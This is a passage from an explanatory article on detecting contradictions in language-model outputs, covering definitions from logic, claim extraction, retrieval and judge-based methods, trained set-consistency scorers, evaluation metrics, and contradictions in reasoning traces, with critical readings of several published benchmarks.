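# Detecting contradictions in long AI outputs and multi-turn answers

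## What counts as a contradiction in a model's output

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Nothing in that process guarantees that its statements will be consistent across a report of several thousand words, pages of working before an answer, or forty replies in one conversation. A contradiction arises when a model asserts things that cannot all be true, for instance that a scientist was born in 1955 and, three paragraphs later, that the same scientist was born in 1960. Contradiction detection is the task of finding such statements. Linguists and computer scientists worked on it for news reports and encyclopedia articles long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them and from formal logic.

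### Claims and sets of claims

The basic unit is the claim, a single statement from a text that can be true or false. One sentence often contains several. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) use the term "atomic fact" for much the same thing, a short statement that carries one piece of information and makes sense on its own. Some claims are implicit. In *VISTA*, a method for checking conversations, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) give the example "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique". It contains one claim about the speaker's ignorance and another about embroidery, and a later sentence could contradict either.

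A commitment is a claim the model has asserted and not withdrawn. A claim that appears only in a question or supposition is not a commitment.

A contradiction in a model's output is an inconsistent set of commitments, meaning that there is no possible situation in which all of them are true. A set of claims is consistent if there is at least one such situation. Logicians also call a consistent set satisfiable, and Marques-Silva (2022) treats the two words as synonyms in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*.

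The strict definition fits everyday language badly. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) prefers a looser one, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. It counts "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, although each could have sold the other a boat. Most work on real text follows the looser definition in practice, which has a drawback discussed below.

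Contradictions need not come in pairs. An example from Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, has three claims:

- A: The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
- B: It does not arrive at 8.
- C: It does not arrive at 9.

| Claims taken together | A situation that makes them all true |
|---|---|
| A and B | The train arrives at 9 |
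| A and C | The train arrives at 8 |
| B and C | The train arrives at 10 |
| A, B and C | None |

This is a set-level contradiction, in which three or more claims are inconsistent together but every smaller selection of them is consistent. A program that compares claims two at a time will miss it, however accurate its comparisons are. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not.

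The three train claims also form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The technical term is minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS. If the text also says that the train has a dining car, the four claims together are inconsistent but not minimal, because without the dining car claim the other three would still contradict each other. A minimal set need not be the smallest one in the text. If the text adds claim D, "the train arrives at 8", then B and D contradict each other on their own, and the text has two minimal inconsistent sets, one with two members and one with three, both containing B. A later section covers how a program finds such sets among hundreds of claims.

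Whether two claims contradict each other often depends on unstated facts. "The train arrives at 8" and "the train arrives at 9" are incompatible only if the train arrives once. In a pair of sentences collected by de Marneffe and colleagues, the Channel Tunnel runs from England to France in one and connects France with Japan in the other. A reader must know that a tunnel joins only two places to see the conflict. The formal definition in Marques-Silva accounts for such facts by separating fixed background knowledge from claims that can be removed. A minimal inconsistent set then contains only the claims needed to produce a contradiction when combined with the background knowledge.

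Adding claims never makes an inconsistent set consistent. No situation makes A, B and C all true, so none can make them all true along with further claims. Song and colleagues include this in their definition, under which a set is inconsistent if any selection of two or more of its statements is inconsistent. An extra sentence can seem to make a text consistent when it actually changes one of the claims. For example, "The timetable changed on Monday" appears to reconcile an arrival at 8 with an arrival at 9, but it replaces "the train arrives at 8" with "the train arrived at 8 until Monday", so the original claim is no longer in the set.

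### What looks like a contradiction and is not

A claim is false when it doesn't match the world, but it may not contradict anything else in the text. "The train arrives at 8" is false if the train arrives at 10, even if the rest of the text is consistent with it. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that an explicit contradiction need not be deceptive. Language models confuse falsehood with contradiction. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) describes tests with statements whose truth depends on other statements, where models could answer "inconsistent". Some of the statements were simply false, and a first round of working through them was enough to show this, but three models called them inconsistent in eight, six and five of eight cases.

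Ambiguity produces many false alarms. One sentence gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles, and another gives the diameter of Titan as 5,100 kilometres. As de Marneffe and colleagues point out, these sentences do not conflict, but a program has to distinguish the two moons. All the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested on Wikipedia often confused people or things that share a name. Their own system also raised false alarms over rounded numbers, a Japanese album title beside its English translation, and undated facts from different years. Readers err in the other direction by assuming that two sentences share a subject. If a report says a woman stabbed her partner because she did not want to watch a football match, and then says a woman passionately wanted to watch it, most people will assume she is the same woman. For this reason, de Marneffe and colleagues count that pair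 as a contradiction. Judging whether ordinary prose contradicts itself therefore involves guessing who and what the words refer to.

The two groups treat reported speech differently. De Marneffe and colleagues mark a contradiction between eyewitness reports that a man jumped over a turnstile and leaked documents describing him walking calmly into the station, although a text can accurately relay both. Semnani and colleagues consider it an error to label "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" a contradiction. The first rule makes sense for an analyst who wants to see where sources disagree. The second is better for a model's own output, because a model that relays two witnesses' accounts is making a claim about what each witness said, not about what happened.

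A model that assumes something for the sake of argument isn't committed to it, so rejecting the assumption later is not a contradiction. For example, a model might write, "Suppose the train arrives at 8. Then the platform would be full by now. It is empty, so the train does not arrive at 8." The passage contains a claim and its negation, but the reasoning is sound. Models often write this way when they compare rival explanations.

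Corrections need more care because the model did commit to the earlier claim. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in which models must explain evidence, separately counts steps where the model explicitly recognises an error or contradiction in its earlier reasoning and changes direction, and unresolved contradictions, where a later step contradicts an earlier claim and the model never acknowledges it. For example, a model that writes "wait, the 8 o'clock does not run on Sundays, so it must be the 9 o'clock" has withdrawn its earlier claim, but if it had switched from 8 to 9 without comment, it would have contradicted itself.

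The last case is a change that the user asked for. Suppose a user has a model write a story in which a train arrives at 8, then asks the model to change the time to 9. The new draft doesn't contradict the old one, because the user replaced the old time. But the new draft would contradict itself if it gave the arrival time as 9 on the first page and 8 on the last.

### What a contradiction proves

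Contradictions are useful because they reveal an error without any outside source. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that two contradictory sentences cannot both be correct, so at least one is wrong. The same holds for larger sets of statements that cannot all be true.

Checking for contradictions matters most when there is no reference to check a claim against. Mündler and colleagues found that online text could not settle 35.2% of the self-contradictions they identified in text from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Reference works can also contradict themselves. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia passages contradict 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia.

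Under a strict definition, two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, so a contradiction proves that at least one is false. The looser definition used for ordinary language also includes statements that are very unlikely to both be true, so a contradiction is only strong evidence of a false claim. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count as a contradiction under the looser definition, but both could be true if they sold each other different boats.

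A contradiction also leaves open how many claims are false. For a train that arrives once, exactly one of A, B and C is false whatever the arrival time, as trying 8, 9 and 10 confirms. But ChatGPT gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman's birth date as 15 August 1955 in one sentence and his birth year as 1960 in another, and the contradiction alone doesn't rule out that both are wrong. Annotators judged both sentences false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, so keeping the more plausible sentence of each pair would have left an error in most cases.

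A contradiction does not show which claim is false. He and colleagues found that models can detect that a text is inconsistent but do badly at isolating the claims that clash, which might be perhaps three out of two hundred. Even after those claims are isolated, someone has to check them against an outside source, such as a timetable, to find out which one is false.

Finding no contradictions in an output proves even less. "The train arrives at 8, it does not arrive at 9, and it leaves again at 8:10" is consistent, but if the train was out of service that day, only the claim that it does not arrive at 9 is true. He et al. warn against equating consistency with truth. They add that conflicts between sources can reflect legitimate disagreement, so a program that deletes claims until the rest agree may remove a correct minority view.

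### Where to look, and what to check with

All the claims in a finished text, such as a report or an article, are meant to be true together, so a checker can collect them and test whether they are consistent.

Contradictions are harder to identify in a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The model may raise an idea, test it and drop it, so the checker has to track which claims still stand. Salimi and colleagues treat traces as written output and do not assume that traces faithfully record the computation inside the model, so on their view a contradiction in a trace is a property of the text.

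In a conversation, commitments build up over many turns, and the user can change them. Lewis and colleagues split each turn into claims and compare them with a reference document and a running store of earlier claims. Their method sorts what it cannot verify into four kinds: contradicted claims, claims that lack evidence, subjective remarks, and abstentions such as "I don't know". Human annotators labelled 888 claims from such conversations and found 213 that lacked evidence but only 8 that were contradicted, even though the researchers had added conversations in which an automatic pass had flagged a contradiction.

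Two kinds of checker compare claims. One is a judge, a language model asked whether given claims are consistent. In Mündler and colleagues' work, the judge receives the opening of a text and two statements about the text's subject, writes an explanation, and then answers yes or no. A judge is convenient because it accepts ordinary sentences and uses its own background knowledge, but it can be badly wrong.

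A solver is a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together. It cannot read English, so somebody or something must first translate the sentences, a step called formalisation. With p for "the train arrives at 8" and q for "the train arrives at 9", the train claims become

p ∨ q, ¬p, ¬q

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". There are four ways of making p and q true or false, and each of them breaks at least one formula, so the solver reports that the set is unsatisfiable. Solvers use much cleverer methods than trying every case: according to Marques-Silva, they routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. Related programs, SMT solvers, handle arithmetic as well, which brings statements like "at least twenty minutes before 9" within reach. The answer is exact for the formulas. If the translation confused two trains, it is an exact answer to the wrong question.

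A model used as a judge can miss most contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test with 380 contradictory descriptions of where objects lie on a fictional map. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recognised the contradiction in 15% of them, and o4-mini, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, did so in about 99%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a test of models with publicly available weights, five models without special training in reasoning scored zero at noticing that their premises were inconsistent. The reasoning models did better, but none reached the benchmark's pass mark of 0.95.

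### Precision, recall and F1

Every description in the test where o4-mini scored 99% was contradictory, so a program that always printed "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. A fair measure also has to count false alarms.

Take 100 passages, of which 20 contain a contradiction. A checker flags 25 passages, and 15 of those flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the checker found, 15/20 or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

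F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Flagging all 100 passages would give perfect recall, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a checker that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of the 100 passages.

Researchers apply the formulas for precision and recall to different things, which can confuse readers who move between papers. He et al. evaluate repairs by counting the claims that a method keeps. Low precision means that the method kept claims it should have removed, and low recall means that it removed good ones. The second fault is called over-pruning, which means removing more claims than necessary to restore consistency.

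Precision also depends on how common contradictions are in the test set. The checker above raises a false alarm on 10 of 80 clean passages, or one in eight. Song and colleagues' test sets each hold 200 consistent and 200 inconsistent examples. With that mix, the same checker would find 150 contradictions and raise 25 false alarms, raising its precision to 0.86 and its F1 to 0.80. Semnani and colleagues estimate that about 3.3% of facts in Wikipedia contradict another fact there. At that rate, only around one in six of the checker's flags would be right.

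## Comparing the claims in a long text

The usual method for checking a finished report or article has five steps. A program splits the text into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, chooses which claims to compare, labels each comparison, and reports the sentences that contradict each other.

Suppose a model writes a long report on a bridge. The first two sentences below come from page 2 and the third from page 30.

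| Sentence in the report | Claim after rewriting |
|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1962. | The bridge opened in 1962. |
| It closed for repairs twelve years later. | The bridge closed for repairs in 1974. |
| Traffic crossed it every day until 1980. | Traffic crossed the bridge every day from its opening until 1980. |

The second and third claims contradict each other. The conflict is hard to see in the original sentences because "twelve years later" gives a date only when read with the previous sentence.

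### From sentences to claims

Most current systems use a language model to split text into claims and rewrite them. Semnani and colleagues gave GPT-4o 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each 100 to 320 characters long, and got back 89,300 claims, or about nine per passage. Splitting text this finely lets a checker flag a wrong date without also flagging the name and place in the same sentence.

The rewriting step replaces pronouns with names and relative dates with actual ones, but it must keep the qualifications. If a report says "critics claimed that the bridge was unsafe" and the program extracts "the bridge was unsafe", the report will appear to contradict a later statement that the bridge passed every inspection. Conversations are harder to split than finished texts, as a later section explains.

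Extraction errors like this one are common among the claims that a checker flags. Semnani and colleagues used a search and a language model to pick out 1,880 of their extracted claims that something else in Wikipedia might contradict. Human annotators then compared those claims with their source paragraphs and kept 955. The loss of almost half probably overstates how often GPT-4o garbles a claim, because garbled claims are more likely than accurate ones to contradict other text and so be selected. Still, it means a checker should show the user the original sentences as well as its rewritten versions.

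Most systems borrow their labelling step from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another, refutes it, or does neither. Most pairs of claims in a report fall into the last group, such as a claim about the year a bridge opened and a claim about its colour.

### How the comparisons multiply

Comparing every pair of N claims takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, which is 435 for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. The 89,300 claims from Wikipedia would take almost four billion.

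False alarms are also a problem. Song and colleagues point out that if one flagged pair is enough to call a text inconsistent, each added claim raises the chance of a false alarm. The table shows how quickly that chance rises if the judge's mistakes are independent.

| Claims in a consistent text | Pairs | Chance of a false alarm if the judge errs on 1 pair in 100 | If it errs on 1 pair in 1,000 |
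|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 4% |
| 30 | 435 | 99% | 35% |
| 100 | 4,950 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A judge that correctly labels 99.9% of consistent pairs would still raise a false alarm on nearly every consistent report of 100 claims. It would also miss contradictions that appear only when three or more claims are combined, as with the three train claims.

### Searching for the claims worth comparing

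Retrieval reduces the number of comparisons. For each claim, a search finds the passages most likely to be about the same thing, and the judge compares the claim only with those. With ten passages per claim, a report of 100 claims needs at most 1,000 comparisons instead of 4,950, and a report of 1,000 claims needs at most 10,000 instead of 499,500.

CLAIRE, which Semnani and colleagues built to look for contradictions in Wikipedia, compares claims at a very large scale. An embedding model first converts every passage, table and information box into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. To check a claim, CLAIRE searches for the nearest passages, and a language model reorders them by relevance. Another model call uses the top 15 to choose the next search, for up to ten steps. CLAIRE can also look up how two people with the same name differ or get an explanation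 of a technical term. It then scores the claim between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia, and a person reviews the claims with high scores.

A contradiction checker has to keep searching after it finds support for a claim, while ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first good piece of evidence. For example, one Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year the French title Duke of Châtellerault was created. A fact-checker who found that table would mark the date as supported, but other passages show that the first duke was born in 1492 and received the title in 1515.

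To estimate how often Wikipedia contradicts itself, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. The researchers call this a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. However, the sample is small, and their 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so the data don't establish that the true rate is at least 3.3%. The other 21 flags were false alarms, so the system needs a human reviewer.

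The 955 checked claims form a test set called WikiCollide. Annotators found 34.7% of them inconsistent with something else in Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues score systems on it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 50%. CLAIRE reached 75.1%, against 73.0% for a single search followed by one judgement on everything found, and 72.2% for judging each retrieved passage separately. Judging passages separately had a higher F1 than CLAIRE, at 70.2% against 69.6%. CLAIRE's repeated searching therefore gained very little on this test. The test may also overstate CLAIRE's performance, because annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had collected, and a claim could be labelled "consistent" because CLAIRE never retrieved the evidence contradicting it.

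CLAIRE did better as a tool for people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each checked one article with CLAIRE and another with whatever search engines and chatbots they liked, spending half an hour on each. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE.

Retrieval fails when two contradictory claims don't look alike. If the bridge report said that the toll office collected money from drivers every day in the 1970s, a search for passages about repairs might never return that sentence. In WikiCollide, 54.7% of the inconsistencies were numerical, often dates that differed by one year, and only 2.7% were logical contradictions that a reader had to infer. Wikipedia may contain few logical contradictions, but similarity search is also much better at finding numerical ones.

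### Making the model write the sentence again

In 2023, Mündler and colleagues had the model write each sentence of a text a second time and compared the two versions, instead of comparing the text's sentences with each other.

The procedure begins with an encyclopedia-style description of a person or thing. A small extraction program breaks each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "he", "was born" and a date. The researchers then give the same model the opening of the description, the subject and the relation, and ask it for a sentence that supplies the missing object. With this method, ChatGPT gave both 1955 and 1960 as the year of William T. Freeman's birth. Mündler and colleagues found that two other prompts worked less well. Asking the model to rephrase the sentence leaves it no room to contradict itself, and asking it to continue the text lets it move to another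 topic.

The study covered four models and 30 subjects, with three descriptions of each subject. For 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote, it produced something incompatible when asked again. The figure was 15.7% for GPT-4 and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. These percentages don't measure contradictions within a single article, since a reader of the original text would see only one of the two incompatible versions.

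The detector had an F1 of 83.7% when ChatGPT judged its own sentence pairs and 86.5% when GPT-4 was the judge. The open models of the time missed most of the contradictions. Llama 2 70B found 45.8% and Vicuna found 25.1%, although Llama 2 70B was right about 95.3% of the pairs it flagged. Checking a description used 79 times as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) as writing it, but at 2023 prices this came to only four cents per description. Each query includes all the text before the sentence being checked, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the length. A forty-page report would therefore cost far more per page to check than the study's descriptions, which were about ten sentences long.

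Mündler and colleagues' method compares two versions of a sentence at the same position in the text. They acknowledge that conflicts between separate passages, such as one on page 2 and another on page 30, are outside its scope.

Newer models still contradict themselves when they answer related questions separately. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o groups of questions about cause and effect. Some questions repeated others with a word changed, such as "more" to "less". GPT-4o's answers were consistent in only 51.1% of the groups. When it checked its own answers, it recognised 39.2% of the inconsistent groups and wrongly marked about a fifth of the consistent ones as inconsistent.

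*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* measures the same problem using orderings. The researchers gave twelve models three lists of 20 historical figures or works and asked them to compare the items two at a time and say which came first. Answers such as A before B, B before C and C before A contradict each other, even though any two of them are consistent. A program put each list in the order that best fit the model's answers, or close to it, and the score is the share of answers that conflict with that order. For recent figures, GPT-4o scored 1.1% and o4-mini 3.7%. For ancient figures, they scored 13.7% and 14.7%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored between 24% and 27% on all three lists.

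These tests count different things from the 2023 study, so they can't show whether models have improved on the 17.7%. The loop method is still worth using on finished texts. If a report makes many claims about the order of events, a program can find a contradiction that involves ten of them as reliably as one that involves three. The method works only for claims that can be put in order, and a wrongly extracted "before" can create a loop that isn't in the text.

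### Asking a judge about the whole text

A simpler approach is to give a model the entire document and ask whether the text contradicts itself and which sentences conflict. This takes one query, and in principle the model can detect contradictions among any number of claims.

In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models identify the contradictory sentences in a document. They used ContraDoc, which has 449 documents with one inserted contradictory sentence each and 442 without one. The documents average about 38 sentences. Asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents, but also 39.9% of the clean ones. It quoted the inserted sentence in 53.6% of the contradictory documents, so in nearly a quarter of them it correctly reported a contradiction but quoted the wrong sentences.

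The researchers also measure evidence precision, the share of quoted sentences that are correct. GPT-4o scored 0.35 on the contradictory documents it flagged. This understates its performance, because ContraDoc marks only the inserted sentence as correct, while the model is prompted for sentences that contradict each other. A perfect answer would usually quote both halves of the contradiction and score 0.50.

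To find more of the clashing sentences, Tan and colleagues propose a method they call redact-and-retry:

1. Ask the model for contradictory sentences.
2. Delete the sentences it quotes and ask again about what remains.
3. Repeat until the model answers that there is no contradiction.
4. Give the model all the sentences it has quoted, and ask it to pick out the ones that are really inconsistent.

Without the last step, GPT-4o quoted the inserted sentence in 63.4% of the contradictory documents (the hit rate), but it quoted 6.4 sentences on average. With the last step, it quoted an average of 2.3 sentences and its hit rate was 57.1%, modestly above the 53.6% from asking once. It isn't clear whether Llama 3.2 90B improved at all. By the paper's formula, the hit rate should equal the share of contradictory documents flagged multiplied by the hit rate among those flagged. The published values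 are 0.616 and 0.707, which multiply to 0.436, but the table gives 0.408, slightly below the 0.412 from asking once.

Deleting sentences can also hide a contradiction. In the train example from the previous section, the claims are that the train arrives at 8 or 9 (A), does not arrive at 8 (B), does not arrive at 9 (C), and arrives at 8 (D). A judge will probably notice the contradiction between B and D first. Once the program deletes both, the remaining claims, A and C, are consistent, so the search ends without reporting that A, B and C contradict each other.

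False alarms are the other weakness. Redact-and-retry doesn't reduce them, because the first answer decides whether the document counts as contradictory. Asking the model to review its answer helped GPT-4o. False alarms on clean documents fell from 39.9% to 14.4%, though the share of contradictory documents it flagged also fell, from 76.3% to 67%. The same request made Llama 3.2 nearly useless, as it flagged only 26.7% of contradictory documents.

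Documents with more than one contradiction are much harder to check fully. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of ContraDoc documents into texts that averaged 76 sentences and had two inserted contradictory sentences each. They asked GPT-4o about each text several times, took a majority vote and pooled the sentences it quoted. It flagged 87.8% of the texts but quoted both inserted sentences in only 4.6%, so correcting only what it quoted would almost always leave a contradiction in the text.

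GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 both date from 2024, and models that reason before answering can be far better at this. The largest difference was in the fictional-map test described earlier, where GPT-4o detected 15% of the contradictory descriptions and o4-mini about 99%. Other results in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* suggest why. When the researchers gave the models coordinates for 20 objects on a map, GPT-4o made no mistakes about which object was north or east of which. When they gave each object's position relative to the previous one instead, GPT-4o got about 72% of the relations wrong, while o4-mini got at most 3% wrong. A model that can't work out where a series of relative positions places an object can't detect that another claim conflicts with that position.

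### Training a scorer for whole sets

Song and colleagues trained a small model, which they call a set-consistency energy network, only to judge whether a set of statements is consistent. It reads all the statements at once, in random order, and produces a single number, the energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. The researchers classify a set as inconsistent if its energy is above a threshold they choose using separate data.

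Training works by comparing sets. For a consistent set S_C and an inconsistent set S_I, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = max(0, E(S_C) − E(S_I) + α)

where E is the energy and α is a margin fixed in advance. Suppose α is 1. If the consistent set has an energy of 0.2 and the inconsistent one 0.7, the loss is 0.2 − 0.7 + 1 = 0.5, and training pushes the two energies further apart. If the inconsistent set has an energy of 1.5, the sum is below zero, the loss is 0, and nothing changes. So the model has to put inconsistent sets above consistent ones by at least the margin.

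Song and colleagues use eight such comparisons. One compares a consistent set with an inconsistent one, and five more do the same with larger sets made by joining smaller ones. The last two compare inconsistent sets with each other. An inconsistent set should get a higher energy than the same kind of set diluted with consistent statements, and two inconsistent sets joined together should get a higher energy than one alone.

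The data come from two older collections. Set-LConVQA contains short questions and answers about a scene, and each of its inconsistent sets includes a contradictory pair, such as one answer that the desk is brown and another that it is pink. Set-SNLI contains sentences combined by logical rules, and some of its contradictions need three statements. In one example, the first statement is that if a couple are walking hand in hand, then a couple are walking together. The second is that no couple is walking together, and the third is that a couple are walking hand in hand, walking together, or both. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three.

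The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 for finding inconsistent sets and the F1 for finding consistent ones. Both OpenAI models reasoned step by step. A program that called every set inconsistent would score 0.416.

| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini, pair by pair | 0.908 | 0.655 |
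| o3-mini, whole set | 0.974 | 0.919 |
| Energy network trained on both collections | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| Energy network trained on Set-LConVQA only | 0.987 | 0.432 |
| Energy network trained on Set-SNLI only | 0.508 | 0.981 |

Both OpenAI models did better when given the whole set than when comparing pairs. This was true even on Set-LConVQA, where a contradictory pair always exists, so the pairwise method must have lost much of its score to false alarms. The energy network is built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, but it did about as well as o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025.

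The last two rows show the network's main weakness. It did little better than calling everything inconsistent when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other. Adding 200 training examples from the new collection raised its score to 0.914 on Set-LConVQA but only to 0.727 on Set-SNLI. Anyone applying it to medical reports, for example, would first need labelled contradictions from such reports.

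Length is a second problem. The sets in Set-LConVQA have 3.4 statements on average, and the longest tests join four sets. When only one of the four was inconsistent, GPT-4o was right in 29% of cases, and Song and colleagues report that such sets are difficult for every model they tried. The energy network's training may make this worse, because it teaches the network to lower the energy of an inconsistent set when consistent statements are added, and to give a large consistent set higher energy than a small one. Both rules move long texts towards the middle of the energy scale, so a long report with one contradiction could end up with a score close to that of a long report with none. The network also has to read every statement in one pass, which may not be possible for a long report.

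The network is better than the language models at identifying the statement responsible for an inconsistency. On sets where removing one particular answer restores consistency, it identified exactly the right answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for o3-mini. The language models found almost all the faulty answers but also flagged good ones, so a program that deletes everything they flag would delete good answers too.

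All of these sets are artificial. On GPT-4o's real answers to the questions about cause and effect, the network identified 54.8% of the inconsistent groups, while GPT-4o found 39.2% by checking its own answers.

### Contradictions that need three documents

Many reports draw on documents found by a search, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the documents contradict each other, the report may too. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, looked at contradictions that involve one, two or three documents. In their three-document example, one document says that the Smiths always go somewhere tropical in winter, another says that they ski every winter, and a third says that they take only one holiday a year, in winter. Any two of these can be true if the Smiths can ski near home or take two trips, but all three are hard to reconcile.

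Checking every combination of documents is impractical. Twenty documents make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the researchers gave each model all the documents at once. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to generate the contradictions. Of the 1,867 test cases, 700 had no contradiction and 320 had one that arises only when three documents are combined.

The best detector was Claude 3 Sonnet itself when it reasoned step by step. It was correct in 95.1% of the cases it flagged but found only 56.6% of the contradictions. Reasoning step by step did not help every model. It cut the share of contradictions that Llama 3.3 70B found from 53.5% to 19.8%.

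Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect, and Llama 3.3 found 89.3% of them. Contradictions among three documents were harder, and those inside a single document were the hardest, with no model finding more than 45.6%. That is a poor result for checking a finished report, which is a single document. Most models did as well or slightly better when the two contradictory documents were far apart in the list.

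The results for three documents are the least reliable, because some of the test cases may not be contradictions. Two expert annotators reviewed 40 of them and saw a conflict in only 17, compared with 84 of 100 for the other two kinds. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle. But one of their published examples isn't a contradiction. Its first two documents are identical descriptions of a painter called David C, and the third says that he devotes all his time to a single pursuit. The third document can't make the first two incompatible, since they say the same thing. A model that correctly answers "no contradiction" to a case like this is marked wrong.

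## Finding contradictions in a reasoning trace

A program that compared every pair of statements in a reasoning trace would flag a lot of sound reasoning as contradictory, because models often try an idea and then drop it.

Suppose a model has to say which train someone should take to reach a 9 o'clock meeting on a Sunday.

| Step | Text of the trace | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fast train arrives at 8:00 and the slow train at 9:15. | Makes two commitments |
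| 2 | Suppose she takes the slow train. She would be late, so she should take the fast one. | Rejects a supposition |
| 3 | Wait, the fast train does not run on Sundays. | Withdraws the advice in step 2 |
| 4 | So she should take the slow train, which will get her there on time. | Contradicts steps 1 and 2 |

Only step 4 creates a contradiction that a checker should report. The model never committed to the slow train in step 2, and it identified its own mistake in step 3. In step 4, it treats the slow train as on time without mentioning the 9:15 arrival.

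### Labelling the steps

AbductionBench, the set of tests in which models must explain evidence, uses two judges to separate these cases. The first splits the trace into numbered steps. The second, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gives a step a 1 if a later step contradicts it and the model being tested never acknowledges the conflict, and a 0 otherwise. In the same query, the second judge also counts explicit self-corrections. Rejecting a possible answer because of the evidence, or adding detail to an earlier claim, counts as neither a contradiction nor a self-correction.

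The label goes on the earlier step. In the train example, steps 1 and 2 would both get a 1, although both are right about the slow train and the mistake is in step 4. The total therefore counts contradicted steps, and one careless sentence can add several to the total.

Salimi and colleagues applied the procedure to traces from eight models on tasks such as diagnosing patients and solving murder mysteries. Unresolved contradictions were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. This difference appeared in the first steps, before the model had mentioned its eventual answer, and the researchers call it the earliest sign in a trace that the answer will be wrong.

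However, nobody could use that sign while the model was still writing, because the label on step 1 depends on the later steps. Length may also explain part of the difference, because each early step in a long trace has more later steps that could contradict it, and longer traces were less accurate in these tests. On short inputs, for instance, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time with two-step traces and 53.1% with eight-step ones. Salimi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers within each dataset, which doesn't remove this effect.

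The contradicted steps also fell in different places for different models. In traces from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, they were most frequent about 15% to 20% of the way through. GPT-5.6-Luna had three peaks, at roughly 15%, 35% and 60%, and openly corrected itself in only 1 of 684 traces. Across all eight models, self-correction around the middle of a trace was more common when the final answer was wrong, so a model that writes "wait" may still answer incorrectly.

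These results depend on a judge whose accuracy nobody has systematically measured. Salimi and colleagues only read random samples of its output and revised the prompts, and two of their published examples are doubtful.

In the first, GPT-5.6-Luna had to identify a murderer in a department store. The judge counted three unresolved contradictions in the four-step trace, which is the maximum because no step follows the last one to contradict it. But the trace is mostly questions and suspicions, and wondering whether someone might be involved doesn't commit the model to any claim. The clearest conflict is that the model calls Justin Tanner a likely suspect in the trace but names Ed Puckett in its final answer. The count leaves this conflict out because the judge's prompt for this measure includes the steps but not the final answer.

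In the second, the researchers use a trace about a stolen book to illustrate a contradiction that begins in the first step. The model decides at once that the evidence points to a character called Rusty, then interprets every clue to fit that conclusion and gives the wrong answer. The model never revisits its unsupported opening claim, and no later step contradicts it, so the first step does not meet the benchmark's own definition of a contradiction.

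Some of the published traces also have bold headings and read like summaries of longer reasoning. If a summary leaves out the sentence that corrects an earlier mistake, a resolved contradiction will look unresolved.

### How well judges find errors in long traces

Most tests of judges on reasoning traces measure how well they find errors of any kind, not just contradictions. An error need not contradict anything else in the trace, but every contradiction involves at least one false claim, so the two tasks overlap. Both require the judge to follow a long text in which the model revises earlier claims.

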